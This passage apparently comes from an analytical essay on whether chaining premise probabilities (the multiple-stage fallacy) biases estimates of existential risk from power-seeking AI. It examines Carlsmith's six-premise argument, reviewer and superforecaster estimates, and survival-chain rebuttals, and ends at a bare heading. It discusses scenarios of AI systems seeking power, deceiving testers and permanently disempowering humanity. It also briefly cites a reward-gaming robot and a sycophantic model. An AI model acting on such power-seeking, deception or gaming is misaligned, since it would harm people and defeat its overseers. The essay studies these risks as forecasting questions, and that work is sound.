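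Carlsmith was worried about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He called them *APS systems*, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
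|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
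| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Fairly modest changes could produce that increase. For example, raising alignment difficulty to 60% and disempowerment to 55% gives 10.6%.

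Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40%, even though he expected it to be very hard to give an AI exactly the right goals. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure, and they don't directly control what goals those systems end up with. But an AI with imperfect goals might still behave well in every situation it meets, and he thought testing would expose many of those that didn't, unless they deceived their testers.

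If alignment is that hard, he thought large failures were much more likely, because some company or government would probably take the risk. But smaller accidents would give people some warning, and a trillion dollars of damage is a lot, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Even after that much damage, humanity would still be far from losing control completely, and the world might respond well enough to prevent it.

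### One milestone and five conditions

The 2070 deadline applies to all six premises, but only the timelines premise is about a capability arriving. The other five are about what people and AI systems do next. As a milestone chain, the argument therefore has one milestone, with a reach probability of 65%, and one stage, with a risk of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 7.9%.

A full chain would also include a probability distribution over arrival dates. Carlsmith gives the chance of APS systems by 2070 but not by 2030 or 2050, and the stage risk depends on the arrival date because the stage always ends in 2070. Suppose APS systems carry a 0.3% risk of catastrophe every year. If they arrive in 2030, the risk by 2070 is 11.3%, but if they arrive in 2065, it is 1.5%. The 7.9% must be an average over all possible arrival dates, and readers can't tell how much weight each date got.

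Carlsmith's argument also has no second milestone. An AI that beats the best humans at hacking and little else could count as an APS system, and so would a superintelligence, which is presumably much more dangerous. Separate stages for the two would let a forecaster update the total as AI passed from one to the other, but Carlsmith's argument allows only one such update. Someone who thinks today's strongest models already qualify can set the timelines premise to 100%, which makes the total 7.9%. The total should probably be higher still, because systems that already exist have 44 years to do harm before 2070, while the 7.9% also covers worlds in which APS systems arrive in the 2060s and have little time.

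### Carlsmith's reply to the multiple-stage charge

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and listed three ways he might be committing it, which match Yudkowsky's complaints. He might not be updating enough on the earlier premises being true. He might be reluctant to call any premise very likely, so that each extra premise lowers the overall probability. And the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

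He accepted that last point. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he thought he would add a percentage point or two to allow for these cases. In the online discussion of his draft, he said only that he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be twice the product.

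Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that the alternatives are biased too. A forecaster who makes a single guess about catastrophe may overlook how many things have to happen first, and some outcomes do require many. He also had two more general doubts about his argument, both of which made him want to lower the numbers. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

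One critic of the draft thought the 5% estimate was itself a sign of error. It implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, but to the critic, the world looked like one where it would. The critic suspected that the number of stages had made the estimate too low. A forecaster in the same discussion disagreed. In this forecaster's experience, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and asking how each event would lead to the next usually lowers the estimate. But the longest chain the forecaster could remember using had four steps.

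In an appendix, Carlsmith also gave a shorter version of the argument with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity so badly that it is an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. If the long list of premises had been pushing his estimate down, the short list should have given a higher number, but it gave a slightly lower one. In the long version, the last three premises multiply to 24.7%, which is more than the 20% he gave them as a single step.

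The appendix also has positive versions of both lists, in which each premise describes a way for things to go well. Either APS systems don't become possible (35%), or if they do, safe ones aren't much harder to build (65%), or if they are, the dangerous ones still don't disempower humanity (80%). Any one of these is enough, and together they give humanity about a 95% chance of avoiding disempowerment.

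This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith himself said. He was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions. The positive probabilities are the negative ones subtracted from 100%. A better test would have given the different versions to different people.

Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used the highest number he found reasonable for each premise, the overall probability came to about 40%.

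### Twelve reviewers

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, gave their own estimates, which varied widely. Nate Soares put the risk above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. The median was a little under 3% and the mean about 17%.

Some of this disagreement was about dates. David Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, and one of the anonymous reviewers gave them more than 99%. But Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave similar estimates on that premise, 75% and 77%, and still disagreed about later ones. Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, while Kokotajlo put them at 75% and 95%.

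Two reviewers also reached the same total, about 2%, for opposite reasons. Wallace's was low mainly because he didn't expect APS systems in time. If they did come, and were hard to align, he thought a trillion-dollar failure was 95% likely. The other anonymous reviewer gave timelines 90% but high-impact failures only 10%, expecting people to learn from early warnings. This reviewer then gave disempowerment 90%, which is consistent with the 10% because it assumes a trillion-dollar failure has happened, and so that the safeguards this reviewer was counting on have already failed.

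Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He may have been correcting for the multiple-stage problem, which he had raised in his review, or adding risks that the premises leave out. Soares gave three probabilities instead of six. Both he and the forecaster Eli Lifland thought it would be better to list the things that must go right.

### Do pessimists stay pessimistic?

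In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), the LessWrong user aront used these reviews to study the multiple-stage fallacy, testing whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others. Aront left out one reviewer with missing answers and divided Soares's combined answers among the premises they covered. Aront then converted the answers to log-odds, a scale on which 1% and 0.1% are clearly different, and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises. Most of the correlations were positive, more than would be likely if each had an even chance of being negative.

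The correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is particularly strong, at 0.91 across the ten reviewers who answered both questions separately. It falls to 0.68 without Thorstad, whose answers were far lower than anyone else's.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* warns readers to put almost no trust in the significance test, which assumes the correlations are independent. They aren't, because they all come from the same small set of answers. Using the correlations as evidence for the fallacy is also a problem because they show that some people are more pessimistic than others across the board, which could be true even if every reviewer had conditioned each answer perfectly on the ones before.

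The pattern suggests that a few general beliefs lie behind many of the answers, and aront argues that these beliefs are hard to revise. Someone who believes that technology often advances in sudden jumps will probably expect alignment to be hard, and will also expect an AI that gets loose to become unstoppable. Someone who believes that society can't resist strong incentives will expect companies both to build APS systems and to deploy them recklessly. Now suppose a forecaster who doubts that sudden jumps are common has to estimate the probability of disempowerment, assuming that alignment turned out to be hard. The forecaster may go on doubting sudden jumps as much as before, even though the assumption is a reason to doubt them less.

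For Carlsmith's argument, at least, aront thinks missing routes to catastrophe mostly don't explain why long chains give low total probabilities, though people usually blame them. If AI does take over, most of Carlsmith's premises will very likely have been true. The exception is alignment difficulty, because humans could also lose control to a large network of AI systems that were each well aligned.

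aront thinks the most important explanation is that forecasters often estimate a risk because someone else thinks it is much higher. If the early premises then come true against a forecaster's expectations, that is evidence for the judgment of the person who predicted them, and the forecaster should start to defer to that person about the later ones. Similarly, a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if each bet had a different rationale. The losses show only that the market has been right, not how to value Boeing better.

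This argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but it also applies in reverse. If a pessimist's early premises turn out false, the pessimist should defer to the optimists. The argument explains why a low estimate should rise quickly as the premises come true, but it doesn't show that the estimate was initially too low. The author acknowledges having seen no good evidence that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice, and is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. One reader offered a quicker proof. If a forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest, the chance of getting through all six without an underestimate is only 8%. This proof is itself a six-stage chain, and it ignores the likelihood that someone who gets one stage right will get the others right too.

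The correlations matter a great deal when combining the reviews. Nine reviewers gave a separate probability for each of the six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the nine totals gives 11.2%. Most of the second figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave high answers to nearly every premise. Averaging premise by premise combines their high answers with the lower answers of other reviewers, and multiplying the six averages compounds the reduction.

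### The superforecasters

In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked some of its *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The superforecasters answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median |
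|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

(The reviewers' premise ranges leave out Soares's combined answers and one answer about catastrophe that probably came from misreading the question.)

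The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their medians imply a 42% chance that APS systems will be possible, in demand and hard to make safe, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%.

Part of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the forecasters' is ethical. Whether AI disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what one values, and Carlsmith saw no particular reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. Replacing their 40% for this premise with his 95% would more than double the product of their medians.

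That product is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave as their total. Neither figure has to be a mistake, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. This can happen when the median forecaster on one premise isn't the median forecaster on the next. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives 20% to both. The median answer to each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. But the forecasters' totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%.

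The product of the medians can also be higher than the median of the products. For the nine reviewers who answered every question, the medians multiply to 9.6%, while the median of their individual products is 3.5%. Several of them gave one very low answer, which greatly reduced their own product but barely affected the median for that premise.

The superforecasters may also have given a total that wasn't the product of their answers. Good Judgment's survey described the multiple-stage fallacy to them and asked whether multiplying gave a different result from a direct estimate. A forecaster who had just read that warning might well have raised the total a little. It's impossible to separate this effect from that of the arithmetic using the medians alone.

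Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk directly, without the premises. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The comparable figure from the premises is about 1.3% (their 1% total divided by their 80% for timelines), so the direct answer is almost five times higher. The direct question covers an extra 130 years, which could explain the whole difference. If AGI arrives in 2050 and the yearly risk never changes, a 1.3% risk over the 20 years to 2070 becomes about 9% over the 150 years to 2200, which is more than the superforecasters gave. But the yearly risk could instead fall sharply after 2070, in which case the multiple-stage fallacy could still have lowered their estimate from the premises.

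The milestones also differ. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems. The definitions allow for some gap, but Carlsmith wondered whether they justified one that large. Testing for bias would require asking two randomly chosen groups the same question, with the same milestone and deadline, and giving only one group the list of premises.

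Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters' numbers. He hadn't found their written arguments persuasive, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He was also unsure how far a good record on short-range questions carries over to questions about 2070. But he admitted that he would have become more confident if their numbers had been higher than his, so he had to become at least a little less confident when they were lower.

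### A distribution for each premise

Carlsmith, his reviewers and the superforecasters gave each premise a single probability. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gave each premise a distribution of probabilities and concluded that the risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the piece for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that at the time put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 15%.

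Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's but dropped the deadline and assumed that AGI would be invented. Bates also added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. The average answers ranged from 57% for disempowerment to 97% for incentives, and their product is 18.7%.

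The respondents also estimated the whole risk directly, and the average was 23.2%. For the experts, the product was 29.6% and the direct estimate was 39.1%. The direct estimate was higher in both cases, as Yudkowsky would predict, but the differences were small enough that Bates described the figures as roughly the same. This is a better comparison than the superforecasters' because both estimates cover the same period, but people who answer both questions in one survey may adjust one answer to fit the other.

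Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no signs of aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across all the runs. This average is taken on the log-odds scale, so like a median it stays near the typical run even when a few runs have a very high risk. The ordinary mean of the same runs was about 9.6%.

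A product of uncertain probabilities nearly always has a mean above its median. Suppose a separate coin flip sets the probability of each of six premises at either 90% or 30%. The most likely result is three of each, which gives a product of 0.9³ × 0.3³, or 2.0%, and this is also the median. Six low values give 0.07%, about two percentage points below the median, and six high values give 53.1%, about 51 points above it. These two results are equally likely, so they pull the mean above the median. The mean is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

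The mean exceeds the median because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. A sum of several independent quantities tends toward a symmetrical bell curve, whose mean and median are the same. Turning the logarithms back into probabilities squeezes the lower half of the curve and stretches the upper half, which raises the mean but doesn't move the median. If the logarithm of the product follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. In the example σ is about 1.35, so the formula gives a ratio of 2.5, close to the true ratio of 2.4. The ratio grows with more premises or more uncertainty about each of them.

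### Which number to report

A forecaster who wants to give the probability of a catastrophe should report the mean, because someone who bets as though the probability were lower will lose money on average. One of Bates's critics illustrated this with a game that a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be biased to land heads 2% or 98% of the time. The player's chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. A player who relied on the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of only about 9%, would turn the bet down.

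Bates replied that there are good reasons to combine forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds. Another commenter quoted a forecasting researcher who knew of two large comparisons in which this method had beaten both the mean and the median. But those comparisons pooled the opinions of different forecasters. Each run of the simulation combines one person's answer about alignment with another's answer about disempowerment, and the two may disagree about nearly everything, so the result isn't anyone's opinion.

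Bates said the strongest objection to the essay was about this mixing. If one person gives all six premises 10% and another gives them all 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%. If each person is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is about 47%. But most of the simulation's runs combine answers from both people, as if each were right about some premises and wrong about others, and any run with at least two of the 10% answers has a total below 1%. The method assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated, the same assumption that halved the combined estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers.

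Bates checked how much difference this made by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead. The geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates thought the change in the geometric figure was tolerable, given how uncertain everything else was. But 17.3% is close to the 18.7% that the survey gave before any simulation, and slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. If a forecaster keeps each respondent's answers together and reports the mean, the estimated risk barely falls.

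The distribution may still be useful for deciding what to do. Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and less on preparing for an average that may not describe either case. Apart from the answers about deliberate misuse, those about disempowerment differed most between the low-risk and high-risk runs, so Bates suggested starting with disempowerment. This advice assumes that the high and low answers describe existing facts that someone could discover. A critic noted that they could also reflect different guesses about things people can still change, such as whether AGI will be available to everyone or only to companies that can afford a safety team. In that case, a funder might do more good by trying to restrict AGI to such companies than by studying how dangerous the world already is.

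Other critics objected to the structure Bates had taken from Carlsmith. When every premise has to hold, one low answer is enough to make the overall probability small, and a survey will always include some people who give low answers. Bates agreed that the structure mattered and said that a search had found no other suitable model. One critic guessed that the same survey would have produced a much higher risk estimate if it had listed things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, and added that this estimate would have been just as misleading.

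## Chains of things that must go right

Carlsmith's six premises are steps toward catastrophe, so a reader who doubts each of them will estimate a low risk. A survival chain lists steps toward safety instead, so doubting each of them leads to a high estimate. If each of six steps has a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% when the steps lead to catastrophe and 98.4% when they lead to survival.

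The positive version of Carlsmith's argument doesn't correct for this, as Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Any one of its good developments is enough for survival, so a forecaster who gives each of six developments even odds will put survival at 63 in 64. Soares wanted Carlsmith to try a list of things that must all go right.

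In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if three things go right: it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is a fairly easy technical problem, and the researchers take the problem seriously and are good at working on it. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He used them to show that the same kind of modest doubts that led Carlsmith to a 5% risk could just as easily lead to 77.5%.

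Soares had a similar problem with his own estimates. He gave the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. He guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower number, and it came to 69%, but he thought both figures were too low.

Carlsmith found the survival chain helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three things. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If there is a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

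He also argued that only some events really require many things to happen. For example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is unlikely however anyone phrases it. If several steps share a cause, he thought the forecaster should make that cause a premise. In the forecast about Trump, the premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

### Fifteen hurdles with a common cause

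In July 2022, Soares published a much longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thought survival was a narrow target, though people kept telling him that he seemed to treat catastrophe as one. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

His list has about fifteen main items in three groups. First, the world has to be in a state where a careful organization can use AI to prevent disaster. This requires a workable plan, a leading organization that accepts it, enough time to carry it out, and governments that don't get in the way. Second, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organization that builds AGI first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without splitting up or leaking its technology.

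Soares didn't assign probabilities to the items, but with a list this long, survival can be unlikely even if each step is likely to go right. Fifteen steps at 86% each leave about a 10% chance of survival.

He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he conceded that they would be partly right. The steps are correlated, because a civilization able to solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He wrote that his estimate of survival couldn't fall below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he listed.

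For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each of the fifteen steps is 98% likely to go well. Otherwise, each step is 50% likely to go well. The average chance per step is 54.8%, and multiplying that across fifteen steps gives a survival chance of about one in 8,300. The correct figure is 7.4%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Adding five more steps would lower survival only to 6.7%, but raising the chance of competence to 50% would raise it to 37%.

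So the long list has surprisingly little effect on the estimate, and most of the disagreement is about competence. Soares's main evidence was the American government's response to COVID, including a ban on private testing. Carlsmith had earlier pointed to nuclear power, where accidents much smaller than a pandemic provoked a strong reaction. Both examples are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a dangerous AI.

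A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which the commenter considered far from certain. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He cited how quickly AlphaGo Zero had surpassed 2,500 years of human learning about Go, which he called a strong hint about science and engineering but not proof. If humanity had a 20% chance of defeating a rogue AI, the chance of survival in the example would rise from 7.4% to about 26%.

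### More than one route to safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, treat survival as something humanity could achieve in several ways. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, lists the four they consider:

- AI never becomes extremely powerful because scientific obstacles prevent it.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
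- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Giving each a 50% chance of working implies a 6.25% risk of destruction, and giving each a 10% chance implies a risk of about 66%.

Most of Soares's hurdles are on the route where people succeed in giving AI safe goals, though he mentioned a few ways of avoiding the problem altogether. The difficulty of one route is less reason for despair if there are others. If each of the four routes had the 22.5% chance from the earlier example, and their outcomes were independent, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving by at least one of them.

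Independence is doubtful, though. Svarc reports that Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent", but outcomes can be related even if the arguments about them are unrelated. For example, a government that can't enforce a ban may also be bad at oversight. Scientific obstacles are more likely to be independent, because they don't depend on anyone's competence.

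### Lifland's win conditions

In a review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game. Good players think about *win conditions*, positions from which they would be confident of winning, and try to reach one. Lifland thought forecasters should ask how the world could reach a lasting state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, the major developers could slow down while safer AIs policed dangerous ones and researchers made progress on alignment.

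This changes which events a forecaster imagines. Carlsmith's premises encourage people to picture a particular AI system, or a group of them, and ask whether it will take over. Lifland asks whether the world will reach a point where nobody deploys a system that could take over. If twenty developers each have an independent 3% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 46%. Lifland thought people have trouble accounting for the number of developers and are reluctant to give the very high probabilities that this number may justify.

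Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he estimated 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including routes the premises leave out. These figures don't show how much the reframing matters, because Lifland might have been more worried than Carlsmith under either framing.

Carlsmith objected that asking about a near-optimal future is too broad because it would bring in people misusing safe AI, disappointing futures with no obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys AIs that disempower it. Lifland answered that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes has to consider which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

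Subtracting the chance of lasting safety from 100% can also overstate the risk by a given date. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of reaching a lasting safe state by 2070 and a 10% chance of catastrophe by then. In the remaining 60% of cases, people are alive but still in danger. A forecaster who subtracts 30% from 100% and reports a 70% risk by 2070 counts those cases as catastrophes. At a yearly risk of 1%, half of them would end in catastrophe after about 69 years, so 70% might be a reasonable estimate for a much later date, but Carlsmith's question is about the risk by 2070.

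### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes the name *reverse multiple-stage fallacy* for making an event look likely by listing many routes to it and giving each too high a probability. Suppose AI could cause a disaster in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 2%. The true probability of disaster is 20%, but a forecaster who gives each way a cautious-sounding 5% gets 50%. If the ways are instead independent, so that more than one can happen, the true probability is about 18% and the forecaster's is about 40%.

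Errors in a sum don't compound as they do in a product. If a forecaster's estimate for every route is two and a half times too high, so is the total, however many routes there are. But dividing the same danger into more routes can inflate the total if the forecaster avoids very small numbers. A 20% risk spread evenly over forty exclusive routes is 0.5% each, and a forecaster who won't go below 2% for any route will get a total of 80%. With sixty routes the total would be 120%, which is clearly impossible.

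The post's author had rarely seen anyone do this calculation explicitly. People usually just say that the case for something is "disjunctive", without stating the exaggerated probabilities behind it. This criticism doesn't apply to every argument with many routes, since the total is too high only if the probabilities of the individual routes are too high.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gave an example that uses years when he criticized the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had named five ways humanity might escape extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI, and gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed. That leaves a 2.6% chance of disaster. The blogger defended these estimates partly by saying that many steps in the argument for doom were uncertain when viewed from the outside.

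Harms imagined someone using the same reasoning to estimate the chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. The person knows little about 2093, but 99% feels reasonable. At 99% a year, the chance of being killed within the century is 63%. To match the blogger's 2.6%, the yearly figure would have to be about 99.97%, and nobody has useful intuitions about which figure is right for 2093. Harms meant this as a warning to an optimist, but it applies just as well to Soares's list.

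### Two dozen changes on the first try

An imaginary dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia uses Yudkowsky's fallacy to criticize a common argument for doom. Doomimir argues that people can correct an AI's mistakes only while it is weaker than they are. Once it is stronger, a dangerous flaw in its goals could be fatal before anyone can fix it. An AI that seemed safe earlier would therefore have to stay safe on the first critical try, and he doesn't think a gradual transition would help.

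Simplicia accepts that the danger is real but asks why it should be so likely. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that also work on examples they haven't seen. If developers test an AI widely and fix the failures they find, its good behavior might carry over to situations where they can no longer correct it. Engineers on land, after all, build machines that work in aircraft and submarines.

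Doomimir asks whether the machines would also work inside the sun. He supposes that two dozen things change as the AI becomes stronger than humans. Even if developers anticipate eighteen of them, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and they will have no solution for the other six.

Simplicia then asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If twenty-four independent changes each have a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, each would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. By the same reasoning, she says, someone could have argued that image generators were impossible because they would have to get hands right, then birds, then composition, then color, and nobody could solve so many problems on the first try. But image generators exist, so the problems can't have been independent. Doomimir agrees that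 her question is stupid but doesn't answer it.

Her comparison is good evidence that such outcomes can depend on one another. A model that learns how pictures work in general gets better at pictures of both hands and birds. An AI's good intentions might be general in the same way. If the same cause decided all twenty-four outcomes, the chance of success in her example would be 95% instead of 29%.

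But image generators didn't succeed on the first try. Early ones often drew hands with too many fingers, and developers saw the bad pictures and trained better models. A user can also throw away a bad picture and ask for another. Doomimir's argument is about failures that nobody gets to correct, so the success of image generators doesn't show that the first attempt will work.

A reader of the dialogue suggested looking at a team's record with earlier problems. If the team finds one problem after another only when something goes wrong, it will probably miss the next one too. If it prevents problems while the stakes are low, or its systems never have any, there is more reason to expect success when the stakes are high. Success at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes, but the record is a better test than asking people to invent twenty-four probabilities.

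### Thorstad's case that the numbers are too high

Thorstad thinks the individual estimates are exaggerated. *Blog update*, a summary of his blog, lists three posts about Carlsmith's report in his series "Exaggerating the risks". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) focuses on the premises that aligned AI is much harder to build and that some misaligned systems will seek power.

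Both rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power is useful for almost anything. Thorstad separates three claims that tend to be conflated under this idea. It is easy to show that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but harder to show that they would pursue it, because agents care about more than one thing. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

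Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but argues that misalignment need not be an existential threat, as with a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The best-known failures come from simple systems. Developers rewarded one for leaving few dry tomatoes in sight, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Thorstad doubts that an AI with a good understanding of morality would make a catastrophic mistake of this kind. He asked GPT-4o, which was already far from the best language model, whether it would give every human a tumor to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

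A good answer in a conversation shows that a model knows what people find acceptable, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had power. In his reply to Bentham's Bulldog, Harms says that he thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly seem friendly because they are too weak to do much harm when they misbehave. He also mentions that training on human approval made GPT-4o sycophantic.

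Thorstad may be right that nobody has established the strong claim, but Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty doesn't require proof of it. The lack of proof can justify rejecting near certainty without justifying an estimate as low as the 0.1% Thorstad gave in his review. Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking also assumes that alignment is hard, while Thorstad's paper treats each premise as a separate, unconditional claim. Someone who accepts Thorstad's doubts could therefore mistakenly lower Carlsmith's estimates twice for the same doubts.

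The effect of his objection depends heavily on the chain. Cutting the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 4% lowers Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 0.5%. In Soares's three-step example, a similar change would cut the chance that alignment is too hard from 25% to 2.5%, but the chance of survival would rise only from 22.5% to about 29%, leaving a 71% risk. The chain still requires 20 years of preparation and a competent research community, even though neither may be needed if AIs have no wish to take over.

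### Do the two chains add up?

Soares's advice suggests a test in which a forecaster estimates the probability of a catastrophe from the chain of things that must go wrong, estimates the probability of avoiding it over the same period from the chain of things that must go right, and adds the two. If both lists are complete, the sum should be 100%, because humanity either suffers the catastrophe or doesn't.

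The two probabilities can't add up to more than 100% if each list is enough to bring about its outcome. Someone who gets 40% for catastrophe and 80% for survival has to lower at least one of them. A sum below 100% means that at least one list leaves out some ways its outcome could happen.

Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 22.5% from Soares's example add up to only 27.6%. The figures come from different people, and Soares disowned his, so neither man has contradicted himself. But a forecaster who believed both figures, and thought Soares's three conditions were enough for survival, would still have to estimate how often the other 72.4% of cases end in catastrophe. In one such case, AI arrives within ten years and alignment is hard, but a trillion-dollar accident frightens governments into stopping in time, so humanity survives without either chain being completed. The total risk is about 12% if a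 tenth of the remaining cases end in catastrophe, and about 70% if nine tenths do.

Rescaling the two figures to add up to 100% gives a risk of about 18%, but this assumes that the missing cases divide between catastrophe and survival in the same ratio as the listed ones. There is no particular reason why they should.

The meaning of the product also depends on whether the items on a list are necessary or merely sufficient. Carlsmith's premises are together sufficient for catastrophe, so their product is a lower bound on the risk. Soares presented his three conditions as necessary for humanity's survival, so their product is an upper bound on the chance of survival. Anyone who accepts both lists and all the numbers must therefore put the risk at 77.5% or more and attribute at most about a fifteenth of it to Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith thought his premises covered at least about half of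 the risk. To hold that view consistently, he had to reject some of the numbers or deny that humanity needs all three conditions, and he denied that it needs all three.

The test works only if forecasters build the two lists separately, which rules out Carlsmith's positive and negative versions because he derived one from the other. Two groups could each take one list, or one forecaster could do them some weeks apart. They would also have to agree beforehand on the deadline, whether to count misuse, and how to classify a world that is still in danger at the deadline. Soares's figure of more than 90% covers "our lifetimes" and leaves out misuse, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a survival estimate that can be added to Carlsmith's 5%.

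## What experiments show about splitting and multiplying probabilities

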